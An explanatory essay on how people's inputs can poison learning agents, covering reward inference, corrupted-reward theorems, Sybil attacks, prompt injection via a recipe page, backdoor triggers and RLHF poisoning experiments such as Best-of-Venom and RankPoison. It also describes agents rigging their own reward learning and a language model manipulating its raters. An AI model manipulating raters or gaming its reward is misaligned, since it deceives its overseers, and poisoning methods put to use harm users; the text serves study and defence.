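# How people's words, gestures and shared data can poison a learning agent, and what source checks can do about it

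## How a learning agent takes in information from people

A learning agent is a computer system whose later behaviour changes with what people tell it, show it or give it. Chatbots are learning agents, and so are robots that learn household tasks from their owners. People inform such systems through human channels: language, ratings, gestures, demonstrations, shared documents and datasets. Anyone who can send true information through these channels can also send false information, and a message alone doesn't prove that it is true. Poisoning is deliberately placing misleading input where an agent will learn from it.

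Research on poisoning began with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for spotting computer worms, and another to a 2008 attack on a spam filter. A 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, then a standard kind of classifier, is often credited with starting the field. The targets have since widened to language models that learn from web text and sample instructions, as *TextCloak* (2026) recounts, and to the actions of agents that use tools, the subject of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

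### What people send, and how a machine reads it

Two invented systems serve as examples here. One is a robot that tidies a family's flat. The other is a chatbot that the family uses for recipes and homework, and that several million other people also use.

A mother teaches a robot in many ways, some of them unintentional. She tells it to keep off the rug and points at the basket where the toys go. She demonstrates how to fold a towel by guiding its arm, and corrects it by shoving the arm aside when it drifts towards a vase. When the robot offers two ways of crossing the room, she picks one. Once, she hits the off switch because it is rolling towards the stairs.

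Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret most of this behaviour. The robot is trying to learn a reward function, a rule that scores how good each course of action is. It treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into something the robot itself might do. For example, leaving the off switch alone stands for the path the robot was about to take, and pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still. The mother pressed it, so the robot infers that standing still scores higher. Pointing can similarly be read as a choice of one object among those in view, though the translation is looser because the person may mean the basket or the corner behind it.

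The mathematics assumes that people usually, though not always, choose the better option. If r(c) is the score of the behaviour that option c stands for, then the probability that a person picks c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule, from the choice it saw to the reward function that would explain it.

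Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, going round the rug scores 1 and crossing it scores 0; under the second, the scores are swapped. With β = 2, a single choice to go round the rug raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 88%, and three such choices raise it to 99.8%. If a guest had instead chosen to cross the rug three times, the robot would be just as sure of the second hypothesis. The formula has no term for who made the choice or whether that person wishes the family well. β allows for clumsy teachers, but not for deliberate deception.

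Jeon and colleagues also point out that people unintentionally reveal information all the time. Shoes lined up at the door suggest that someone cares about tidy shoes, and a robot can learn from that without anyone addressing it. A visitor who moves the shoes therefore also affects what the robot learns, if only slightly.

The chatbot learns mostly from web pages whose writers did not have chatbots in mind, and from people the developer paid to write or judge answers. It learns far less from the family, who type questions, upload files and occasionally click a thumbs up or thumbs down.

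### Where each input turns into learning

A sentence typed to a chatbot does not change the underlying model. The model processes it along with the rest of the conversation, and its effect ends with the session unless the sentence is stored or used for training.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. Developers gather this text from the public web, and there is too much for anyone to read. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that are small by commercial standards on up to 260 billion tokens.

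The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically depend on crowdworkers or open-source volunteers for such examples and find them hard to vet. The robot's equivalent would be a library of demonstrations that the manufacturer recorded in many homes.

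In preference tuning, people compare answers and say which is better. The developer often uses these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how a human would rate an answer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgments therefore affect training beyond the answers they compared, because the reward model scores many answers that no rater saw. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

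Ordinary users can also influence the training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* lists the setting as "Improve the model for everyone", but this training can spread bad lessons to all users as well as good ones.

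Information can also reach an agent by two other routes, neither of which changes the model itself. The first is persistent memory, which consists of notes that an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes details that users ask ChatGPT to keep, such as dietary preferences, and information it draws from earlier chats by itself. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that OpenAI's system made from it. The second route is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages while it works. If someone edits the family's shared list of allergies, the chatbot's next menu changes without any training.

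| Where the input goes | How long the change lasts | Whom it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current conversation | Until the session ends | One user |
| A retrieved document | As long as it stays in the collection | Anyone whose question brings it up |
| Persistent memory | Until someone deletes the note and whatever it came from | Usually one user; a whole household if they share a robot |
| Fine-tuning or preference tuning | Until the developer replaces the model or trains the change away | Every user of that model |
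| Pretraining | The same, and it may survive later tuning | Every user, including users of other products built on the model |

The last two rows are the least certain. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a behaviour they had planted, and that the speed varied with how they had planted it. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites experiments in which pretraining poison survived both fine-tuning and preference tuning.

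The robot may also keep learning while it works, through reinforcement learning. It acts, records what happened and what reward it got, updates its behavior and acts again. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, note that an attacker might alter any part of that record. In their example of a recommendation system, an attacker could fake a click (the reward), change a teenager's recorded age (the observation) or insert a recommendation that the system never made (the action). Mistakes can compound because each update affects what the agent tries next, and therefore what it learns from.

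### Poisoning and three things that resemble it

Suppose the chatbot assures the father that a cake contains no nuts when in fact it does. This could have happened in at least four ways.

Someone who alters recipe pages expecting the developer to train on them is poisoning the data. A cook who forgets to list the almonds has made an honest error, which is misleading input without intent to mislead. Both could produce the same model. Vassilev and colleagues leave non-adversarial flaws like the cook's out of their taxonomy, but these flaws can still harm a family with a nut allergy, and a defence that looks only for malice will miss them. Intent still matters because an attacker can choose the recipe where the omission will do most harm and reword the page to get past a filter, which a forgetful cook does not do.

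A third possibility is prompt injection, where an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. The chatbot opened a recipe page while answering, and the page contained a line telling it to leave out allergy warnings. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so a model can mistake a sentence in a web page for an instruction. Prompt injection alone does not change what the agent has learned, and its effect ends once the page is no longer in the agent's context. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, between poisoning, which changes the learned policy, and attacks that fool a trained agent without changing its policy.

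Prompt injection and poisoning are harder to tell apart when an agent has memory or retrieves documents. If injected text gets the agent to save a false note, the injection has become a poisoning, because the note will affect later conversations. Vassilev and colleagues class the poisoning of a retrieval collection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker works through a document rather than talking to the agent. Others would call it poisoning whenever the document stays in place to mislead later answers. Both labels are defensible, so a reader comparing studies needs to know which one each study uses.

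In the fourth case, the agent misleads its own teachers. Perhaps users gave reassuring answers more thumbs up than cautious ones, and training on those ratings made the chatbot more reassuring than the facts justified. Similarly, the robot pushes the toys under the sofa. The mother sees a clear floor and praises the robot, which strengthens the habit. She is who she appears to be and her rating is sincere, but it rests on misleading evidence, so checking her identity or honesty would not catch the problem.

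### Backdoors, and how to count them

Poisoning can make an agent worse at everything or change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present.

Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot to lock the front door at night, using 10,000 recorded demonstrations. An attacker has planted 50 of them, in which a green umbrella stands in the hall and the door stays unlocked. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Testers try the trained robot on 200 evenings with the green umbrella in the hall, and it leaves the door unlocked on 180 of them. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, is therefore 90%. The robot still locks the door on evenings without the umbrella, so a tester who doesn't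 know about the umbrella would see nothing wrong.

For this reason, the attack success rate should be read alongside other figures. Souly and colleagues also report how often a model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and how often it does so when it meets something similar to the trigger (a blue umbrella, in the robot's case). High scores on both mean that the backdoor is precise, which makes it harder to discover by accident.

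A very low poisoning rate is not reassuring unless one also knows how many poisoned documents it represents. In the same experiments, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and the attack worked on both.

### Who might mislead an agent

Attackers differ mainly in what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send a model queries from those who control its training data, the documents it reads while working, or the model itself. In everyday terms, there are five kinds of people to consider.

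- An outsider has no account and no contract, but can publish web pages that end up in pretraining or that an agent later looks up. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an outsider may be able to buy one of the domains and change what it serves.
- An ordinary user controls their own conversations, ratings and uploaded files, and usually a memory that affects only them. Where the developer trains on conversations, their influence can reach everyone. One user with many accounts can pass for a crowd, which is called a Sybil attack.
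- A paid rater or example writer supplies the material for fine-tuning and preference tuning. Souly and colleagues observe that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who do this work, and add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of altering the public web.
- A data supplier can alter a whole collection before the developer sees it, or hand over a ready-trained model with a backdoor already inside. If someone else adds the labels, the supplier's power shrinks, and attacks under that limit go by the name of clean-label poisoning.
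- The operator, meaning the company that runs the chatbot or sells the robot, writes the standing instructions, picks the data and can change the code. Any defence that the operator runs is no defence against the operator.

Provenance is a record of where an input came from, who handled it and whether anyone changed it. In the simplest case, a dataset's publisher posts a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file, and whoever downloads the file recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

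Source trust is the weight an agent gives a source (a person, an account or an organisation) based on the source's record, incentives or authority. In the rug example, the robot could apply source trust by using a smaller β for guests than for the mother. At β = 0, the robot would learn nothing from a guest's choices.

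## Theory: why a message cannot prove its own truth

A liar can send any message that an honest person can, so to judge whether a message is true, a learning agent needs outside information, such as knowledge of the sender, reports from other people or a test of its own. Several research groups have proved versions of this for particular kinds of learner, and some have worked out how much outside information is enough.

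### How the choice model treats a liar

In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The formula covers many human channels because only the options the person might have chosen and the robot behaviour that each option stands for change between them.

| What the person does | Options the robot assumes they had | What the chosen option stands for |
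| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares two routes | The two routes on offer | That route |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they might have given | A random route among those that obey the instruction |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they might have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Presses the off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | The path so far, then standing still |

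When learning from language, a robot also draws on what the speaker chose not to say. A robot told to "keep out of the water" could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, so the robot infers that it should go somewhere dry. That inference makes sense only if the speaker is trying to help.

All these inferences assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick the better option. Suppose the robot assumes β = 2, as in the rug example, but a guest chooses by flipping a coin. The guest's true β is 0 and the choices carry no information, yet the robot updates on each one. After three flips, the robot is always at least 88% sure of one hypothesis, and a quarter of the time it is 99.8% sure. More data makes this worse, because over 100 flips the numbers of heads and tails differ by about eight on average, and a margin of eight gives odds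 of roughly nine million to one for one hypothesis.

A guest with β = −2 prefers the worse option, as a liar would. If going round the rug is better, this guest crosses it 88% of the time. The robot then becomes confident in the wrong answer exactly as fast as it would become confident in the right one by watching an honest guest.

One remedy is to estimate β for each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that inferring it from behaviour helps. This should work for the coin-flipper, whose choices contradict each other, but it doesn't work for the liar. β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Consistent behaviour therefore reveals the size of β but not its sign. For example, a guest who wants the robot off the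 rug but lies about it behaves just like an honest guest who wants it on the rug.

The robot's initial trust in the guest therefore limits how much it can learn from them. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the guest is honest (β = 2) and gives a 10% chance that they are a liar (β = −2). If the guest chooses once to go round the rug, the robot's probability that going round is better rises from 50% to 80%. More such choices push that probability towards 90% but never past it.

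### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

Honest people also depart from the formula, because they are short-sighted, over-optimistic or clumsy with the controls. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how badly such departures can distort the reward a robot infers.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. They proved that for any set of recorded demonstrations, there could be a person whose true reward function is far from the one the robot infers, even though the person's behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model in every situation. The recorded actions are exactly this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's probabilities only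 at the exact recorded actions. A narrow spike in probability at one steering angle barely changes the overall distribution, but it can change which reward function best explains that angle.

Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely in practice. Their encouraging result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out people who already prefer an option and then turn against it as its reward rises. Under that condition,

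expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

where c is a constant from the condition and the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the person and the model choose. Better models of people then guarantee a tighter limit on the error. Some simple navigation problems violate the condition. But many natural biases satisfy it, and in gridworlds, a Lunar Lander game and data from human demonstrators, small modelling errors did not lead to large reward errors.

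That is reassuring about honest error, but it is much weaker protection against poisoning, because an attacker can construct the very inputs that are unlikely to arise naturally. A liar also makes the robot's model of the person much less accurate than a small modelling error would. In the rug example, the divergence between a person with β = 1.8 and a robot that assumes β = 2 is about 0.002. For a liar with β = −2 it is about 1.5, more than 600 times as large, and the bound on the reward error grows in proportion.

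### Teaching and poisoning are the same optimisation

Suppose a robot has to learn how dirty a shirt must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before it belongs in the wash. If the robot learns from random labelled shirts, it needs about 1,000 to place the cut-off within 0.001. If it picks which shirts to ask about, it needs about ten, because each answer can halve the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs to show it only two labelled shirts, one just below the cut-off and one just above.

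Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use an example of this kind to introduce a general problem. A teacher has a target model θ* in mind and knows the student's learning algorithm A, which turns a dataset D into a model A(D). The teacher chooses D to minimise

distance(A(D), θ*) + η × cost(D),

where η sets how much the teacher cares about keeping the lesson short. A poisoner starts from a dataset D that already exists and chooses a change δ to minimise

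distance(A(D + δ), θ*) + η × size(δ).

Here θ* is the model the attacker wants, and a small δ is harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as a special case of teaching. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the two mathematically equivalent, with the adversary as the teacher.

An agent that learns quickly from a few well-chosen examples will therefore also be misled quickly by a few well-chosen lies, unless it can tell teachers apart. Restricting an attacker to correct labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if the attacker shows the robot only shirts with dirt levels of 0.1 and 0.9, both correctly labelled, the robot could put the cut-off anywhere in between.

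Keeping the learning algorithm secret also helps somewhat. Zhu and colleagues describe a student that always shrinks its estimates towards zero, so the teacher has to exaggerate to compensate. A teacher who doesn't know how strongly the student shrinks its estimates can't hit the target exactly with a finite dataset, but may be able to find out by giving the student a few examples and asking for a prediction. An attacker could do the same, and secrecy makes an honest teacher's work harder too.

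### Rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, made no assumption about how people choose and let the feedback be wrong in any way at all. They began with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions move the agent between states, and a reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. To this they added a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes

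R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

and never sees R(s) itself. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues also have in mind bugs in scoring programs and supervisors whom someone has deceived.

An agent is judged by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows from the start which world it is in. Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret across all possible worlds.

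Their no-free-lunch theorem says that when every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the mother gives the robot 1 for putting toys in the basket and 0 for pushing them under the sofa. In one world she wants them in the basket and rates sincerely, while in the mirror world she wants them under the sofa and gives every rating backwards. The robot receives the same ratings in both worlds, so it acts the same in both. Over 100 rounds of tidying, its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 100. If it always uses the basket, it earns 100 in one world and nothing in the other. Choosing at random earns about 50 in each, and no strategy can guarantee more.

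Any world with true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s has a mirror world. Its true reward is 1 − R(s), and its corruption function flips this back before applying the original corruption, so that C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Both worlds therefore give the same observed reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. The theorem is useful because it shows that some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable.

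Preferring simpler explanations may not help a learner rule out the backwards mother, even though her story is more complicated than the sincere one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a learner that watches a person's behaviour and tries to work out what they want. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. A planner that pursues its reward and a planner that works against the opposite reward produce identical behaviour. The second description needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is almost as short as the first. Some absurd descriptions are likely to be shorter still, such as a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it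 can't get from observation alone.

### Careful reasoning is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next made the problem much easier. They assumed that some states are safe, meaning feedback there is always true, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states are well rewarded.

They then considered two agents that reason with Bayes' rule. One tries to maximise observed reward, so it chooses a corrupt state such as the shower. The other tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. Both can fail almost completely. In the worst case, each falls short of the best possible reward by an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states and the maximum reward per step is 1.

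Suppose there are ten risky rooms, of which at most two are corrupt. The agent explores them all and settles on the kitchen, which looks best from the ratings. But the kitchen could actually be the worst room, with a reward of 0.1, and the room that looked worst could be the best, with a reward of 1. The agent would see the same ratings, and only those two would be false. It would stay in the kitchen forever and lose 0.9 per step. With 100 rooms, it could lose 0.99 per step.

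The safe states don't help here, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns only about the state it is in. A trustworthy rating in the hall concerns only the hall, so nothing the agent sees elsewhere will contradict the false rating in the kitchen.

### What would be enough

An agent may instead be able to learn about the kitchen while standing somewhere else, by hearing a story about kitchens or asking someone in the hall. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They proved that an agent can then learn the whole true reward function if it can learn about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote identifies the true reward, because at most q reports can be false and the true ones all agree.

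Their smallest example has two states, here a hall and a bathroom, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the hall's reward first and the bathroom's second, with a question mark for a reward the agent can't observe from its current state.

| How the agent learns | What it observes in the hall | What it observes in the bathroom | Possible true rewards |
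| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About both rooms from each room | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Only about the room it is in | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that the reports from both rooms were false, which the assumption rules out. The ordinary agent can exclude only (1, 0), so it can't tell whether the bathroom is really good or the hall really bad.

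Two observation points are enough in this example only because they agree. If the reports from the hall and the bathroom had differed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which. A third point would break the tie, which is why the theorem requires more than 2q points, meaning three for one corrupt state and five for two.

When no such feedback is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward passes a threshold, instead of settling in the one that looks best. If at most q of the N states are corrupt, then under the same assumptions about easy movement and plentiful reward, its average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, while the two Bayesian agents can lose nearly 1. Random choice helps because the most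 damaging false ratings are on the states the agent would otherwise have chosen.

These results are about corrupt places. Everitt and colleagues' positive result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor. They say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions, so applying the theorem to liars goes beyond their work.

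An agent can apply the same majority vote to people's answers. If at most two people in a group will lie about a question, and everyone else knows the answer and gives it, then the majority answer from any five of them is correct. But the theorem holds only if every uncorrupted report is correct, and honest people make mistakes and disagree about what they want. The agent also has to know that the five answers come from five different people.

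### Counting sources, not messages

Suppose a source has a 0.9 probability of being always right and a 0.1 probability of being always wrong. The agent must judge whether a cleaning fluid is safe for the rug, and it starts with both answers equally likely. If the source says the fluid is safe, the odds become 9 to 1 that it is.

The source then repeats the message four more times. All five messages came from an always-right source if the fluid is safe, and from an always-wrong source if it is not. These types have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the odds that the fluid is safe are still 9 to 1.

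Now suppose five independent sources of this kind each say once that the fluid is safe. Each message multiplies the odds by 9, so they rise to 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. The chance of error drops from 10% to less than 0.002%.

A Sybil attacker with five accounts makes the first case look like the second, and the agent ends up 6,561 times more confident than it should be. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities this way, and they state that each signal must be independent of the others given the true reward. This condition can fail without malice, as when five recipe sites copy one careless cook and should count as a single source.

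Even a small doubt about independence greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that one party controls all five accounts. The odds fall from 59,049 to 1 to about 121 to 1, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that possibility. With 50 unanimous accounts and the same 5% doubt, the odds fall further, to about 10 to 1. Fifty independent sources that are each wrong a tenth of the time would all agree on the truth only about once in 200 tries, so their unanimity suggests that one party controls them. A rule for weighting sources therefore needs to estimate how they are related as well as how reliable each one is.

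### When it pays to be honest

The 0.9 in this example was an assumption. One way to estimate such a figure is to consider what the source wants. In the economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The messages cost nothing and the receiver can't check them, which economists call cheap talk. Both sides know how far their interests differ.

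In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount b. Suppose a detergent salesman knows how many cups a load of washing needs, and always wants the robot to use 0.1 cups more. If the robot believed him, he would add 0.1 to every answer and get what he wanted. If the robot understood his motives, it would subtract 0.1, he would respond by adding more, and the robot would soon learn nothing from his precise numbers.

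A less precise message can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the salesman says "a little" when the load needs less than 0.3 cups and "a lot" otherwise, and the robot uses 0.15 or 0.65 cups. When the load needs exactly 0.3 cups, he wants the robot to use 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Below that threshold he prefers 0.15 and above it he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. If b were 0.25 or more, even these two messages would not be credible, and the robot should ignore him. He can convey the exact number only when b is 0.

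A poisoner wants the agent to get things wrong, so their interests may not overlap at all. An agent that knew it was dealing with such a sender would learn nothing from cheap talk. The agents in the earlier theorems don't know whom they are dealing with, and neither do most systems that learn from strangers. The analysis also assumes a single exchange with no consequences for the sender. A salesman who expects to come back, or who would have to pay for ruined clothes, has more reason to tell the truth.

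### Agents that choose their own teachers

In all these cases the false information comes from outside. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that mislead themselves, because they learn what to want while already trying to get it. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if medicine is, so the banker's reward is easier to earn. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and so chooses what to want by choosing which parent to ask.

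Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's own actions change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They prove that the rewards in any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent accepts an outcome that is worse under every reward function it might learn. For example, if there is a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would lead to a score of 1.

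They also trained simple agents in a small grid where the money, the stethoscope and the father were each one step from the start, and the mother was two steps away. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without asking, it counted each career as 50% likely to be right, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the parents' standard, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9.

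Balancing the averages does not solve the problem. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which colour it will play. Each colour's win is still the goal half the time, so the process is not riggable. But after the swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, which is easier to achieve because the agent can lose on purpose.

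A stronger requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts the agent can't change. For example, if the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them just reveals their view. A designer can also base the reward on a counterfactual, such as what a person would have written an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the person would otherwise have written.

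An agent that can choose its sources may drift towards whoever sets the easiest standard, and experimenters have since seen a language model learn to manipulate its raters. An attacker could exploit this by offering an easier standard than the family's, and a riggable agent would seek the attacker out. The counterfactual approach protects against the agent's own interference, but not against a person who would have lied in the note anyway.

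### From the proofs to real systems

The impossibility results cover every world that fits the data, including implausible ones. A real robot has also seen many homes, and parents in hardly any of them praise the opposite of what they want. That experience lets the robot judge the sincere mother more likely than her mirror image, but only if the experience is itself sound. Attackers can corrupt it by poisoning the robot's pretraining data.

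Many claims also have consequences that an agent can check for itself, sometimes easily. It can test the cleaning fluid on a corner of the rug, or read the ingredients on a packet of flour. Claims about what people want are harder to check, because the only evidence is often more of what people say and do.

The positive results are weaker in practice than they appear. The theorem on decoupled feedback guarantees that the agent will learn the true rewards in a finite time, and its proof gives an upper limit on that time. For a toy house with ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most five steps between any two states, the limit is about 21 billion steps. A sensible agent would learn far faster than the randomly moving agent in the proof, but experiments are needed to measure how much faster. Hong and colleagues likewise bound the error in the reward's parameters but not the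 harm the agent then does, because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large error in behaviour.

These theorems concern learners that apply Bayes' rule, fit a model in a specified way or plan perfectly towards a stated goal. None of them describes a large language model. They can't be used to predict that 250 poisoned documents will be enough to plant a backdoor, or how long the backdoor will survive further training. They also take the number of corrupt sources, q, as given. Nobody knows that number for the public web, and an attacker who can open new accounts can raise it at will.

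## Experiments with human ratings and preferences

A language model's developer turns each rating into a term in a training formula, and the formula determines how far one false rating can move the model. The model doesn't reason about its raters the way the agents in these theorems do.

### How a rating changes a model

Suppose a rater sees two answers to a question about reheating rice and marks one as better. To train a reward model on such comparisons, the developer uses the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with just two options. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, then the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

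P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

An unexpected rating changes the scores more than an expected one. If the safe answer about rice already scores 3 points more than an unsafe one, the formula gives a 95% probability that a rater will pick it. One false rating then changes the scores about 20 times as much as one honest rating. Enough honest ratings can still outweigh the false ones. When 5% of the ratings on this pair are false, the scores settle with the safe answer about 2.9 points ahead. But honest people have to rate the same pair, or something close to it. If a liar is the only person who rates answers on some subject, there are no honest ratings to offset his.

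To train the chatbot on these scores, developers usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises

average score − λ × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and a frozen copy of its starting version. A large λ keeps the chatbot close to that copy. (Most papers write β for λ, but β already stands for a person's reliability here.) Best-of-N is a simpler method, in which the chatbot writes N answers to each prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the one with the highest score.

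Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For each comparison, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. If π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the copy, the loss is

−log σ( λ log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − λ log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

This is the reward model's formula again, with λ log(π/π₀) in place of the score. The rating now acts on the chatbot itself.

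Both methods need comparisons, but most users only click a thumb on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from that. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the loss for one vote as

1 − σ( f λ ( log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − z ) ),

where f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and z measures how far the chatbot has drifted overall. A thumbs up makes the answer more likely compared with that general drift, and a thumbs down makes it less likely. The push fades once the answer's probability has moved a long way.

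### Attackers who write or relabel the data

Paying raters is expensive, so developers often use preference datasets that someone else has published. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to such a dataset, writing the answers as well as picking the winners. The attacker wants the chatbot to mention a particular company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, either favourably or unfavourably. The attack uses no trigger, so any user might see the result.

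The team added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%). They also put the planted answers into the fine-tuning data. On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model scored a planted answer above the one people had originally preferred in 22% of cases. Poisoning raised that to 88%, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

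Best-of-N training then amplified the pattern. In each of three rounds, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt and the reward model picked one. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers mentioned a soft drink, but the reward model always ranked those highest, about 81% of the next round's training examples would mention it, because that is the chance that at least one of 32 answers does.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers after three rounds. Eighteen of the 24 attacks met this standard. Ten of the 12 attacks that aimed at praise ended with the wanted mention in at least 95% of answers, while criticism was harder to plant. People would soon notice a chatbot that praised a soft drink in nearly every reply, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to limit the effect to relevant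 questions. The team did not try this.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who could reverse preference labels but not write answers. They designed their method, RankPoison, to make a 7-billion-parameter chatbot give longer answers, which cost customers more when a provider charges by the token. They reversed 5% of the labels in a large safety dataset, choosing those whose reversal would favour length most and disturb safety judgments least. The resulting chatbot gave longer answers than one trained on the original labels on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86.

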